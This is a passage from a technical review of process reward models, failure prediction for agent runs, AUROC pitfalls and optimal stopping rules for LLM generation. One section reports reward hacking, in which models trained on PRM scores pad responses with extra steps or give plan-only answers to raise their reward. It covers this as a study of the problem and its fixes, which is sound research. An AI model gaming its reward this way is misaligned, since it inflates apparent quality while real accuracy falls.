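The proof assumes that the errors of different candidates are independent, that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, and that candidates rank the same by expected partial score as by expected final score. But candidates that branch from the same prefix may well share an error, and a good, unusual approach may start with a low score. Cheshmi and colleagues name programming with backtracking as a case where the method could reject the candidate that would have finished with the best score.

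More importantly, "best" here means the candidate that the PRM would score highest at the end of the step. The bound concerns how well the PRM's earlier scores agree with its end-of-step scores, so it could hold even if the search discards the only candidate that leads to the right answer.

Cheshmi and colleagues also state that the risk falls exponentially with τ, although τ does not appear in the bound. That claim follows if each token adds an independent amount to the score, because the gap then grows like τ and the noise like √τ. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the final score of an L-token step is √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the step. The measured correlation was 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. If the formula is right, the steps were only about 50 to 80 tokens long, so a 64-token fragment contained most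 of a typical step.

The headline result is that early rejection cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and no loss of accuracy. The detailed results are less uniform. On SAT-MATH, a set of school-level questions, accuracy and the reduction in computation were as follows:

| Model and number of candidates | No early rejection | τ = 32 | τ = 64 | τ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
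| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1% | 30.8% (5.5×) | 32.6% (5.5×) | 34.6% (6.3×) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1% | 42.1% (1.4×) | 42.8% (1.6×) | 40.6% (1.8×) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9% | 41.5% (2.8×) | 45.7% (4.6×) | 47.1% (4.9×) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 50.2% (1.8×) | 53.5% (1.9×) | 56.8% (2.4×) |

Llama lost accuracy in every row, and lost the most where the savings were largest. Qwen usually gained accuracy. Cheshmi and colleagues explain that Qwen writes long, exploratory solutions, so early rejection makes room for more promising ones. But if the PRM's scores for full steps were reliable, scoring only part of each step should not improve accuracy, so the gains also suggest that the full-step scores were poor.

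*Early rejection* can also use the model's hidden activations. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses them to drop weak reasoning attempts partway through, and reports better accuracy and lower latency than earlier pruning methods on competition mathematics and science questions.

### Why search helps less on long reasoning

If a PRM scores unfinished solutions well, using it to guide search should work better than using it to choose among finished ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested this on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the PRM made for it. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions by their last score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% at best, and greedy search with 20 options per step reached 71.2%, although search generated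 considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight finished solutions was right 79.8% of the time.

The correlation between the PRM's score and whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variance in outcomes that the score accounted for, about 25% near the end and 14% earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the drop to the PRM's training. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since even the best possible predictor usually does worse on earlier prefixes.

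Reasoning models write far longer solutions, with false starts and corrections. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that PRM-guided beam search does not consistently beat methods without a PRM on such reasoning. They attribute this to the expected quality of the steps, which either declines throughout or rises to a peak and then declines. Their method, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, ends the search at the peak. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a score and the average of its neighbors. If recent scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a new score of 0.60 has a z-score of −2.5, a sign that quality may be falling. The method beat both ordinary PRM-guided search and search without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks.

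Stopping at a peak makes sense only because these scores are not values. With a fixed policy, a value has no predictable decline.

A predictor trained on long reasoning can still guide search. In *Value-Guided Search*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million long reasoning traces, without dividing them into steps. With search guided by this model, a small DeepSeek reasoning model averaged 45.7% accuracy on four competition benchmarks, using 64 generations per problem. An outside summary, Papernotes' *Value-Guided Search*, reports that with 256 generations on AIME 2025, accuracy was 46.7% with the value model and 38.9% with a Qwen PRM more than four times its size. Majority voting also reached 38.9%. Length is therefore only part of the problem, and PRMs trained on short, tidy solutions also seem to transfer badly to long ones.

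### What selection does to errors

Search adds error even if the PRM is right on average, because it favors prefixes whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 32 prefixes all have a value of 0.5, and the PRM's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 32 scores will average about 0.71, which overstates that prefix's value by 0.21. The overstatement averages 0.06 with two candidates and 0.14 with eight.

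Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive this bias from extreme value theory. For many candidates it is roughly σ√(2 ln n), so it grows in proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of candidates n. (At n = 32 this rough formula gives 0.26, and their more exact one gives 0.21.)

Because of this bias, a halting rule that continues whenever the best score exceeds 0.7 would continue about half the time in this example, although no prefix has a true value above 0.5. Scoring the winner again with fresh rollouts removes the bias, because those rollouts were not used to choose it. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score is on average 0.29 above the mean, but its true value is only 0.15 above. Selection still finds a better prefix in that case, but half of the prefix's apparent advantage is noise.

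Dalal and colleagues go further and calculate a number of candidates beyond which search should do harm:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

Here Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates. For Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 8. But the derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. With nine candidates, the correct one still gets the highest score about 69% of the time, while a random choice would find it 11% of the time. Independent noise of equal size inflates the winner's score, but it can't make the winner worse on average than a random candidate. That can happen only if the errors systematically favor bad candidates.

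Their experiments include an example of such errors. Three models answered 5,975 questions with beam search, guided once by a PRM and once by the model's own *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable it finds the text. Keeping four of 16 candidates at each step with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over no selection. With perplexity, accuracy barely changed for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Predictable text is apparently often wrong in the same way.

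Systematic errors tend to affect similar prefixes alike, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring prefixes can end up with variations on one overrated idea. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) therefore keeps prefixes that score high and also differ from each other. This method requires no retraining, improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

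### When the score becomes a reward

Training a language model on PRM scores is a stronger form of selection. Each update makes highly scored steps more likely, so over thousands of updates the model learns to produce steps that the PRM overrates. The score then keeps rising while accuracy falls, which is called *reward hacking*. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often useful for choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because of severe reward hacking.

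If the reward is the sum of all step scores, a model can hack it by adding pointless steps. When the steps score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 1.9, and an extra step with a score of 0.9 raises it to 2.8. *Stop Summation* (2025) uses the minimum of the later scores instead, so the extra step does not raise the reward. Training collapsed almost at once with summed rewards, but with the minimum it matched training on checked answers and was about three times as efficient. Some hacking remained, including responses that only planned a solution and others with a single step or none. Adding a small number of checked answers reduced it further, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B then reached an average accuracy of 53.3% on five benchmarks.

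Rewarding progress also removes the reward for padding. The four changes in the worked solution add up to 0.4, the final value minus the initial one, and a step that leaves the value unchanged adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues used differences between PUM's scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any reward for right answers. Average accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 47.9% for an ordinary PRM and 48.8% for PQM. With the ordinary PRM and PQM, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the model learned to write longer responses that scored well. GRPO with checked answers alone reached 55.2%. Adding PUM's rewards raised this to 58.1%, while adding the ordinary PRM's lowered it to 53.6%.

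## Separating the difficulty of a task from the course of a run

An agent attempted two SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use these 20 runs to show how a predictor can score well without reading any of them. Suppose it gives every run of the first task a success probability of 0.9 and every run of the second 0.1. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 comparisons between a successful run and a failed one. The predictor orders 81 correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on 18, so its AUROC is 0.90. Every comparison between runs of the same task is a tie, so its AUROC within each task is 0.50.

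These scores are good forecasts at the start of a run, when the value of the prefix is the model's success rate on the task. But they stay the same whatever the agent does next. A monitor is supposed to detect how the value has changed since the start, and an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show whether it can.

### Why pooled AUROC mostly compares tasks

*Pooled AUROC* uses every comparison between a successful run and a failed one. *Within-task AUROC* uses only those in which the same model attempted the same task. Let w be the share of comparisons that are within-task. Since AUROC is an average over comparisons, it splits into two parts:

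A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82.

The share w shrinks as a benchmark grows. Suppose one model attempts U tasks r times each, with a success rate of q_u on task u and q̄ overall. Task u contributes r·q_u × r·(1 − q_u) within-task comparisons, out of U·r·q̄ × U·r·(1 − q̄) in total. Therefore

w = (1/U) · mean[q_u(1 − q_u)] / (q̄(1 − q̄))

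The factor after 1/U is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies within tasks. For the two Django tasks, w is ½ × 0.09/0.25 = 0.18. With 500 tasks, w can't exceed 0.2%, however many times the model attempts each one. With a single attempt per task, w is zero.

In one collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was 0.068%, which means that about a third of the variance was within tasks. If the cross-task comparisons stayed the same, increasing the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.0003 to the pooled figure. A predictor that recognised failing runs would also do better on cross-task comparisons, so a high pooled AUROC may well reflect information about the run, but it doesn't prove that.

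*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same split for reasoning problems and describes a problem with one way of measuring difficulty. Scoring each run by the success rate of the task's other attempts keeps the run's own outcome out of its score. In the first Django task, each success then scores 8/9 and the only failure scores 9/9. The failure ranks above every success, so the within-task AUROC is 0, even though the score contains no information about the course of any run.

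Position in the run causes a similar problem when every step counts as a separate item. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies an agent in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. About 20% of the agent's runs succeeded, but only 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs are much longer. A score that falls as the step number rises therefore predicts success well. In recorded runs from three environments, step number and output length alone reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Comparing runs only at the same step removes this advantage.

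The choice of where to cut a run can also leak information about the rest of it. For example, a cut at 25% of the final length reveals how long the run will be. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a subtler leak in an earlier test on school mathematics, which cut each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This kept the correct number out of the predictor's input, but made the input's length depend on whether the solution contained the right answer. Cutting at fixed positions avoids both leaks, but short runs end before the later cuts, so a fair comparison between cuts has to use the same runs at every cut.

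### How much agents' runs reveal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed five sets of repeated attempts. Only mixed tasks, which the same model both solved and failed, contribute within-task comparisons.

| Collection | Model behind the agent | Runs | Tasks | Mixed | Within-task share w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
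| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | Not reported |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains of assistant work, while the other datasets contain only software tasks. For comparison, the researchers built a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, but its within-task AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level.

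Nobody has such an oracle for a new task, but rough knowledge of its difficulty can be enough to predict the outcome. On LiveClawBench, predicting from the benchmark's own difficulty tier and domain gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that read the beginning of the run. On the two large coding collections, predicting from the issue text and repository name gave an AUROC of only about 0.60.

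For SWE-agent, predictors based on the agent's behaviour and the words in the run gave these results:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task figure stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled figure was about 0.67.

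Existing monitors did no better early on. The rebuilt *Automata from Agent Traces* predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. *EarlyEval*, tested on SWE-rebench, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

Linear probes on hidden activations averaged 0.513 within tasks for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. For Qwen, only one combination of layer and turn remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with a score of 0.551. The length classifier that had beaten the Laguna probes on pooled runs scored 0.50 within tasks.

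### The same test on reasoning

Earlier papers reported that hidden activations predict whether a reasoning model will answer correctly, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut first checked how much difficulty alone could explain. In a public set of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.873. This success rate is a crude measure of difficulty, because 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

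Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that uses the activations of the first four tokens, using 128 competition problems with 256 solutions each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496. It was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

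The pooled AUROC fell as the model wrote more, to 0.68 after eight tokens and about 0.55 after 32. The best possible forecast can't get worse with a longer prefix, so the probe's input must have lost information. Bulut attributes this to the activations at the latest token reflecting the problem statement less and less as the model writes.

### Where others found a signal

Some findings that seem to disagree use a different measure. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on activations predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, a crafting game. At that point, a behavioural predictor based on token probabilities, lengths and error messages was barely better than chance. But the AUROCs are pooled across tasks, so a probe can score well by detecting which tasks are hard, even though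 Ruan and colleagues kept training and test tasks separate. The behavioural predictor had no access to the task description, so the activations may have predicted failure better only because they encode the task. Each task had four or eight attempts, so the same data could be used to test whether probes distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

Other differences come from when the prediction is made. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. They followed the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs throughout, so the increase did not come from short runs dropping out. For Laguna, within-task AUROC reached 0.656 on complete runs. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and also learns from intermediate test results, so its savings are consistent with weak signals at the start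 of a run.

The clearest evidence of late information comes from Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut a finished solution after 75% of its length, let the model write the rest again and check whether the answer stays the same. Let r_C be the chance that a correct answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. Since the check has only two results, its AUROC within a problem is

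A_within = 1/2 + (r_C − r_W)/2

For GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science questions, r_C was 66.0% and r_W was 22.3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Across five models and four benchmarks, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was the highest of the compared methods in 15 of 20 cases. The method needs a finished answer and the final length, so it can't serve as an early monitor, but the results show that solutions to the same problem differ measurably by that stage.

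Predicting which attempts at a task will succeed also seems to be harder for stronger models. On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of predictors for its runs. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A typical model had only about 29 mixed tasks with three attempts each, which gives a standard error of about 0.075, so the results for the strongest models are compatible with chance. In the much larger SWE-agent samples, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Weaker models may fail in more visible ways, such as repeating commands, but these comparisons don't establish the cause.

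Two studies found an early signal within tasks, and timing can't explain these results. Kirin used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe read the model's activations during the first 48 tokens of solutions to logic puzzles, before any answer appeared, and predicted which solutions would be right with a pooled AUROC of 0.758. On further questions, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted about as well as the activations. But in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. If all pairs were independent, the standard error would be 5 points, so this is well above chance. The same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on another version of the model.

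Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its probability of eventual success at every step. In ALFWorld, this raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward, but did not detectably improve the within-task AUROC. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13) and by 0.27 at the first step. Training also raised the agent's success rate in TextWorld from 15% to 26%, so the runs before and after training came from different policies.

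Failure can apparently be detected from the start when the model answers hastily, while a long attempt that goes wrong later looks much like a successful one. In Bulut's data, a separate probe for each problem predicted failure after four tokens in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered without reasoning. Similarly, Kirin's signal was strongest where the wrong solution would state its answer first.

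### What the null results rule out

To interpret the size of a within-task AUROC, suppose a model solves a task half the time, and a signal divides its runs into two equal groups with success probabilities of 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The within-task AUROC is then 0.5 + d. In this example, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a 55% chance of success in one group and 45% in the other.

The AUROC of the Laguna probes had a standard error of 0.019, based on 142 mixed tasks. A true AUROC of 0.554 would have produced a significant result 80% of the time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues conclude that the early signal is weak but do not claim it is absent, and an AUROC of 0.53 remains quite possible. The 95% interval for Bulut's four-token probe runs from 0.466 to 0.527. Giving every comparison equal weight, instead of weighting problems by their failures, raises the upper end to 0.562. Both studies rule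 out a strong average signal for the probes they tested.

Another of Bulut's tests rules out much less. It measured whether adding 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, improves a forecast based on the problem alone. The AUROC on 33 held-out runs rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change is −0.05 to +0.17, so the added statistics could make the forecast slightly worse or almost perfect.

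An average near 0.5 can also hide exceptions. The three problems with a clear early signal contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affected Bulut's average. And a failed probe doesn't prove that the value is the same for all runs of a task, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe on one token's activations can't use.

Rollouts avoid that limitation. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sampled 8 to 16 continuations from many points in failed solutions by two Qwen3 models. In more than half of these solutions, the estimated chance of success never rose above 10%. The difficulty of the problem is enough to explain these failures. In the next largest group, the chance fell to 10% or below partway through, usually late, and stayed there. It was often already low just before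 the drop, so some earlier warning may exist. But none of the individual probes they tested located the drop better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

### Which decisions difficulty can support

Difficulty is useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, in what order and with which model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this benefit by replaying recorded runs. A strategy repeatedly picks a task, draws one of its runs at random and deducts that run's tokens from a budget. The goal is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

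With a budget of 2 million tokens, the Qwen agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 167 when the tasks were ranked by Laguna's success rate divided by Qwen's average token use, and would have solved 173 with perfect knowledge of Qwen's own success rates. The ranking worked because the same tasks tended to be hard for both models, whose success rates had a correlation of 0.86. It also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since the averages came from the runs being replayed.

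Stopping runs early did not help. On Laguna's runs, using a monitor that acted after five turns led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than allocation by difficulty, and no more than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to allocation by difficulty reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, though all the 95% intervals included zero. In simulations of better monitors, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million, whereas early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. In the example with two equal groups, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to success probabilities of 84% and 16%, and 0.93 to probabilities of 93% and 7%.

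A likely reason for the high threshold is that good allocation leaves few failures to stop. With a small budget, allocation picks tasks that the model nearly always solves, so most alarms would be false, which fits the higher threshold for the smaller budget. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help between 2 and 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million. The thresholds also depend on the goal. Someone who needs one particular task solved can't switch to an easier one, so a weaker monitor might be useful to them.

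Difficulty can't choose between attempts at the same task, because it is the same for all of them. That makes it no help in picking the best of several solutions. It is also of little use for deciding whether to restart, which depends on whether the current prefix is better than an empty one. Bulut tested this on 89 mathematics problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The test cut a solution after t tokens, sampled continuations with a budget of B further tokens, and compared their success rate p̂ with the success rate R̂ of fresh attempts that had the same total budget:

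advantage(t) = p̂(t; B) − R̂(t + B)

Only one of the 178 model-problem pairs had a prefix that led to success at least 75% of the time, beat fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points, and could not be replaced by a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens. Long prefixes that led to success often had a smaller advantage over fresh attempts. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases with an exactly matched budget, by a median of 31 percentage points. Long prefixes therefore mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unreachable solution possible.

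For a decision made mid-run, the formula undervalues the prefix. The first t tokens are already spent, so the prefix should be compared with fresh attempts that have only B tokens. However, the nine prefixes were selected because their continuations usually succeeded, so they provide little evidence about the unpromising prefixes that a monitor is meant to stop.

The benefit of a restart also differed between the models. On problems that they did not solve almost immediately, raising the token limit for fresh attempts from 1,024 to 8,192 increased Ministral's solve rate from 0% to 79%, while Gemma's stayed between 10% and 12%. Ministral therefore loses mainly tokens when a long prefix is abandoned, whereas Gemma gains little from either continuing or restarting. Handing Gemma's hard problems to a stronger model would make more sense, and that decision requires only an estimate of difficulty.

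## The halting rule and the value of waiting

Whether to stop a run depends on the forecast of its outcome, the value of stopping, and the cost of the remaining steps. A *halting rule* uses only the prefix to determine whether to stop. The *fallback reward* r is the value of stopping, measured on the same scale as success. If stopping means handing the task to a stronger model that would solve it 60% of the time, and calling that model costs the equivalent of 0.1, then r is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

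### Working backwards from the end

The *continuation value* C(h) is the expected reward of going on for at least one more step and deciding well afterwards. Let c be the cost of the next step and W(h) the highest expected reward that any rule can reach from the prefix h. Then

C(h_t) = E[W(h_t+1) | h_t] − c

W(h_t) = max{r, C(h_t)}

When the run is over, W equals the outcome Y. From that we can compute C one step before the end, then W at that step, and so on back to the start. The best rule stops as soon as r is at least C(h). Mathematicians call choosing when to stop in this way an optimal stopping problem.

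In the two-module example, the coding agent starts with a value of 0.6, and its first step changes that to 0.9 or 0.3. Suppose the first step costs 0.05, the rest of the run costs 0.1, and the fallback is worth r = 0.5. If the agent opens the right module, finishing the run is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should continue. If it opens the wrong one, finishing is worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it should stop and take the fallback. The two modules are equally likely, so the continuation value at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.6, which is more than r, and the run is worth starting. If nobody could stop the run after the first step, it would be worth only 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, and it would be better to use the fallback immediately.

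V(h) is the value if the run continues to its end, while C(h) includes the option to stop later. Real outputs have too many possible prefixes to calculate C exactly by working backward, so developers either learn C from data or ignore the option and compare V with r.

### When a low value is worth waiting out

Ignoring the option to halt later can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the value is 0.3, the fallback reward is 0.35, and the next step will reveal whether the agent has found the cause of the bug. The value rises to 0.9 with probability 0.25 and falls to 0.1 with probability 0.75. The average is still 0.3, as the martingale property requires.

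A rule that stops whenever V is below r stops now and earns 0.35. Waiting one step and then choosing the better option earns

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.4875

Waiting is therefore right unless the step costs more than 0.1375. More generally, if V₁ is the value after the next step and finishing from there costs nothing extra, waiting is worthwhile when

E[max(V₁ − r, 0)] > c

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. If the next step could only move the value to 0.32 or 0.28, the left-hand side would be zero, and stopping at once would be right at any positive cost. The current value is 0.3 in both cases, so no threshold on V can distinguish them.

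### Dynamic abstention

The rule that compares V with r has been studied most fully by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*. They add one action to the model's vocabulary, abstaining, which ends the response and earns r. A finished response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model abstains in a share α of runs and a share S of the finished responses is correct, the average reward is

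J = α·r + (1 − α)·S

Their rule, *dynamic value-thresholding*, checks V before every token and abstains the first time it is below r. If V is known exactly, this is never worse than always finishing. Let V_τ be the value at the moment of abstention. Finishing from there would earn V_τ on average, and abstaining earns r, so the gain over a model that never abstains is

E[(r − V_τ) · 1{the rule abstains}]

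This can't be negative, because the rule abstains only when V_τ is below r. In the waiting example the gain is 0.05.

A single check at a fixed later position can still beat the rule. Davidov and colleagues prove that the advantage of a check before token k is at most

E[1{the rule abstained before k} · max(V_k−1 − r, 0)]

where V_k−1 is the value that the run would have reached by then. This *recovery term* covers runs that the rule gave up and that would have recovered. In the waiting example it is 0.1375, exactly the difference between 0.4875 and 0.35. The term is zero for a check on the prompt alone, which no abstention can precede, and also if runs that fall below r never recover by position k.

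The paper also shows that the best rule must abstain exactly when generating one more token and then following the rule has an expected reward below r. In an appendix, the paper concludes that value-thresholding meets this condition, but the calculation sets the value of everything after the next token to zero. In the waiting example, that expected reward is 0.4875, so value-thresholding violates the condition. The guarantee against always finishing has a separate proof and still holds.

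Another of the paper's theorems is that value-thresholding is optimal if the underlying model is the best possible one and there is no penalty for departing from a reference model. Such a model always produces a correct answer if one exists. Its value never changes during a response, so waiting has no benefit, and it never abstains on a solvable problem. A more useful condition for real models is that once the value falls below r, it stays there. If this holds and there is no penalty for using tokens, stopping as soon as the value falls below r is optimal.

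Without such a condition, the rule can gain almost nothing. If no single token changes the value by more than L, and the rule abstains on the prompt alone in a share α₁ of cases, the gain over always finishing is at most

α₁·r + (α − α₁)·L

Suppose the value starts at 0.6 and moves in tiny steps until it reaches 0 or 1, and the reward for abstaining, r, is 0.5. If runs are stopped when the value falls to 0.5, four fifths of them stop there and the rest succeed. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as without abstaining. Waiting until the value falls to 0.1 would raise the average to 0.78, because many runs recover from 0.5 but few from 0.1.

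The formula for J has no penalty for generating tokens, so it favours waiting. Abstaining now can't do better than abstaining one token later, as long as the response doesn't end in between. Saving computation is a large part of the reason to stop early, so a practical rule should include a penalty for the computation used.

### A probe at every token

To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues trained a probe, a two-layer neural network, on the model's final-layer activations, labeling every token with the outcome of its response. They compared it with three methods that decide at a single position: using the same kind of probe, asking the model whether it can answer correctly, and fine-tuning the model to abstain. Each of the three decided either before the first token or at a fixed later point, after 20 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and after 100 on the much harder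 OlympiadBench. The table gives the share of correct answers among the problems that were not abandoned.

| Model and benchmark | Share abandoned | No abstention | Best fixed later check | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 70% | 87% | 87.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70% | 88% | 88.5% | 99.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 90% | 16% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 90% | 43% | 75% | 91% |

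On OlympiadBench, the best check before the first token reached 34% for Phi-3 and 69% for Qwen. The probe that read every token did better at every abstention rate. It saved less computation than a probe on the prompt because the model had to generate some text first. It saved 63% to 86% as much when abandoning a tenth of the problems, and 92% to 95% as much when abandoning nine tenths. On average, it stopped the model within the first half of a response.

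Some of this advantage may come from length. A response survives only if its score stays above the threshold at every token. This favours short responses, and wrong solutions tend to be longer. A comparison with a rule based on length alone would show how much of the advantage length explains. The experiments show that many checks beat one, but not that the first crossing is the best moment to stop, because they don't include a rule that estimates the benefit of waiting.

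The same method worked for avoiding toxic text. Qwen2.5-7B continued sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 for training and 500 for testing, and Claude judged whether each completed sentence was toxic. When the probe stopped 30% of the continuations and replaced them with a refusal, none of the remaining sentences was toxic. There were about 350 of them, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The strongest alternative, asking the model in advance, had to stop 60% of the continuations to leave no toxic sentences.

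The theory assumes that V is known, but the probe's estimates of V were miscalibrated. This did little harm in the experiments because Davidov and colleagues did not use r as the threshold. They set the threshold on separate data to produce a chosen abstention rate, and the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Only the order of the scores matters when the threshold is set this way, so squaring every score would not change any decision.

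Errors that change the order of the scores matter. The researchers added random noise to the scores, scaled to the standard deviation of the lowest score in each response. Noise of one standard deviation lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1% to 2%, and two standard deviations lowered it by 7% to 9%. OlympiadBench was more sensitive, but abstaining still helped at every noise level tested. A probe trained on one benchmark also beat the alternatives on the other. However, using a fallback's known value, such as 0.5, as the threshold requires calibrated scores.

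### Stopping when the answer is good enough

So far, stopping has meant giving up on the run. A reasoning model can also stop because it is ready to answer. The reward for stopping is then the chance A(h) that an answer given now is correct, and this changes as the reasoning continues. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, write the problem with a price λ per token:

W(h_t) = max{ A(h_t), E[W(h_t+1) − λ · (tokens in the next step) | h_t] }

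The best rule stops when A(h) is at least the second term. The level of V is no reason here to stop or continue. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives the example of two solutions that will each end correctly with probability 0.5. If the current answer is right with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other, stopping raises the probability of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second. V can also stay flat while A rises or falls, because only V has to be a martingale.

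Many early-exit methods stop once A(h) exceeds a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best such threshold can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible reward. Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1, each additional token reduces the reward by 0.01, and an immediate answer is right 1% of the time. In half of all cases one more token leads to the right answer, and in the other half 100 more tokens lead to a wrong one. A rule that continues only in the first kind of case has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. A threshold on A can't distinguish the two kinds, so its expected reward is at most 0.01.

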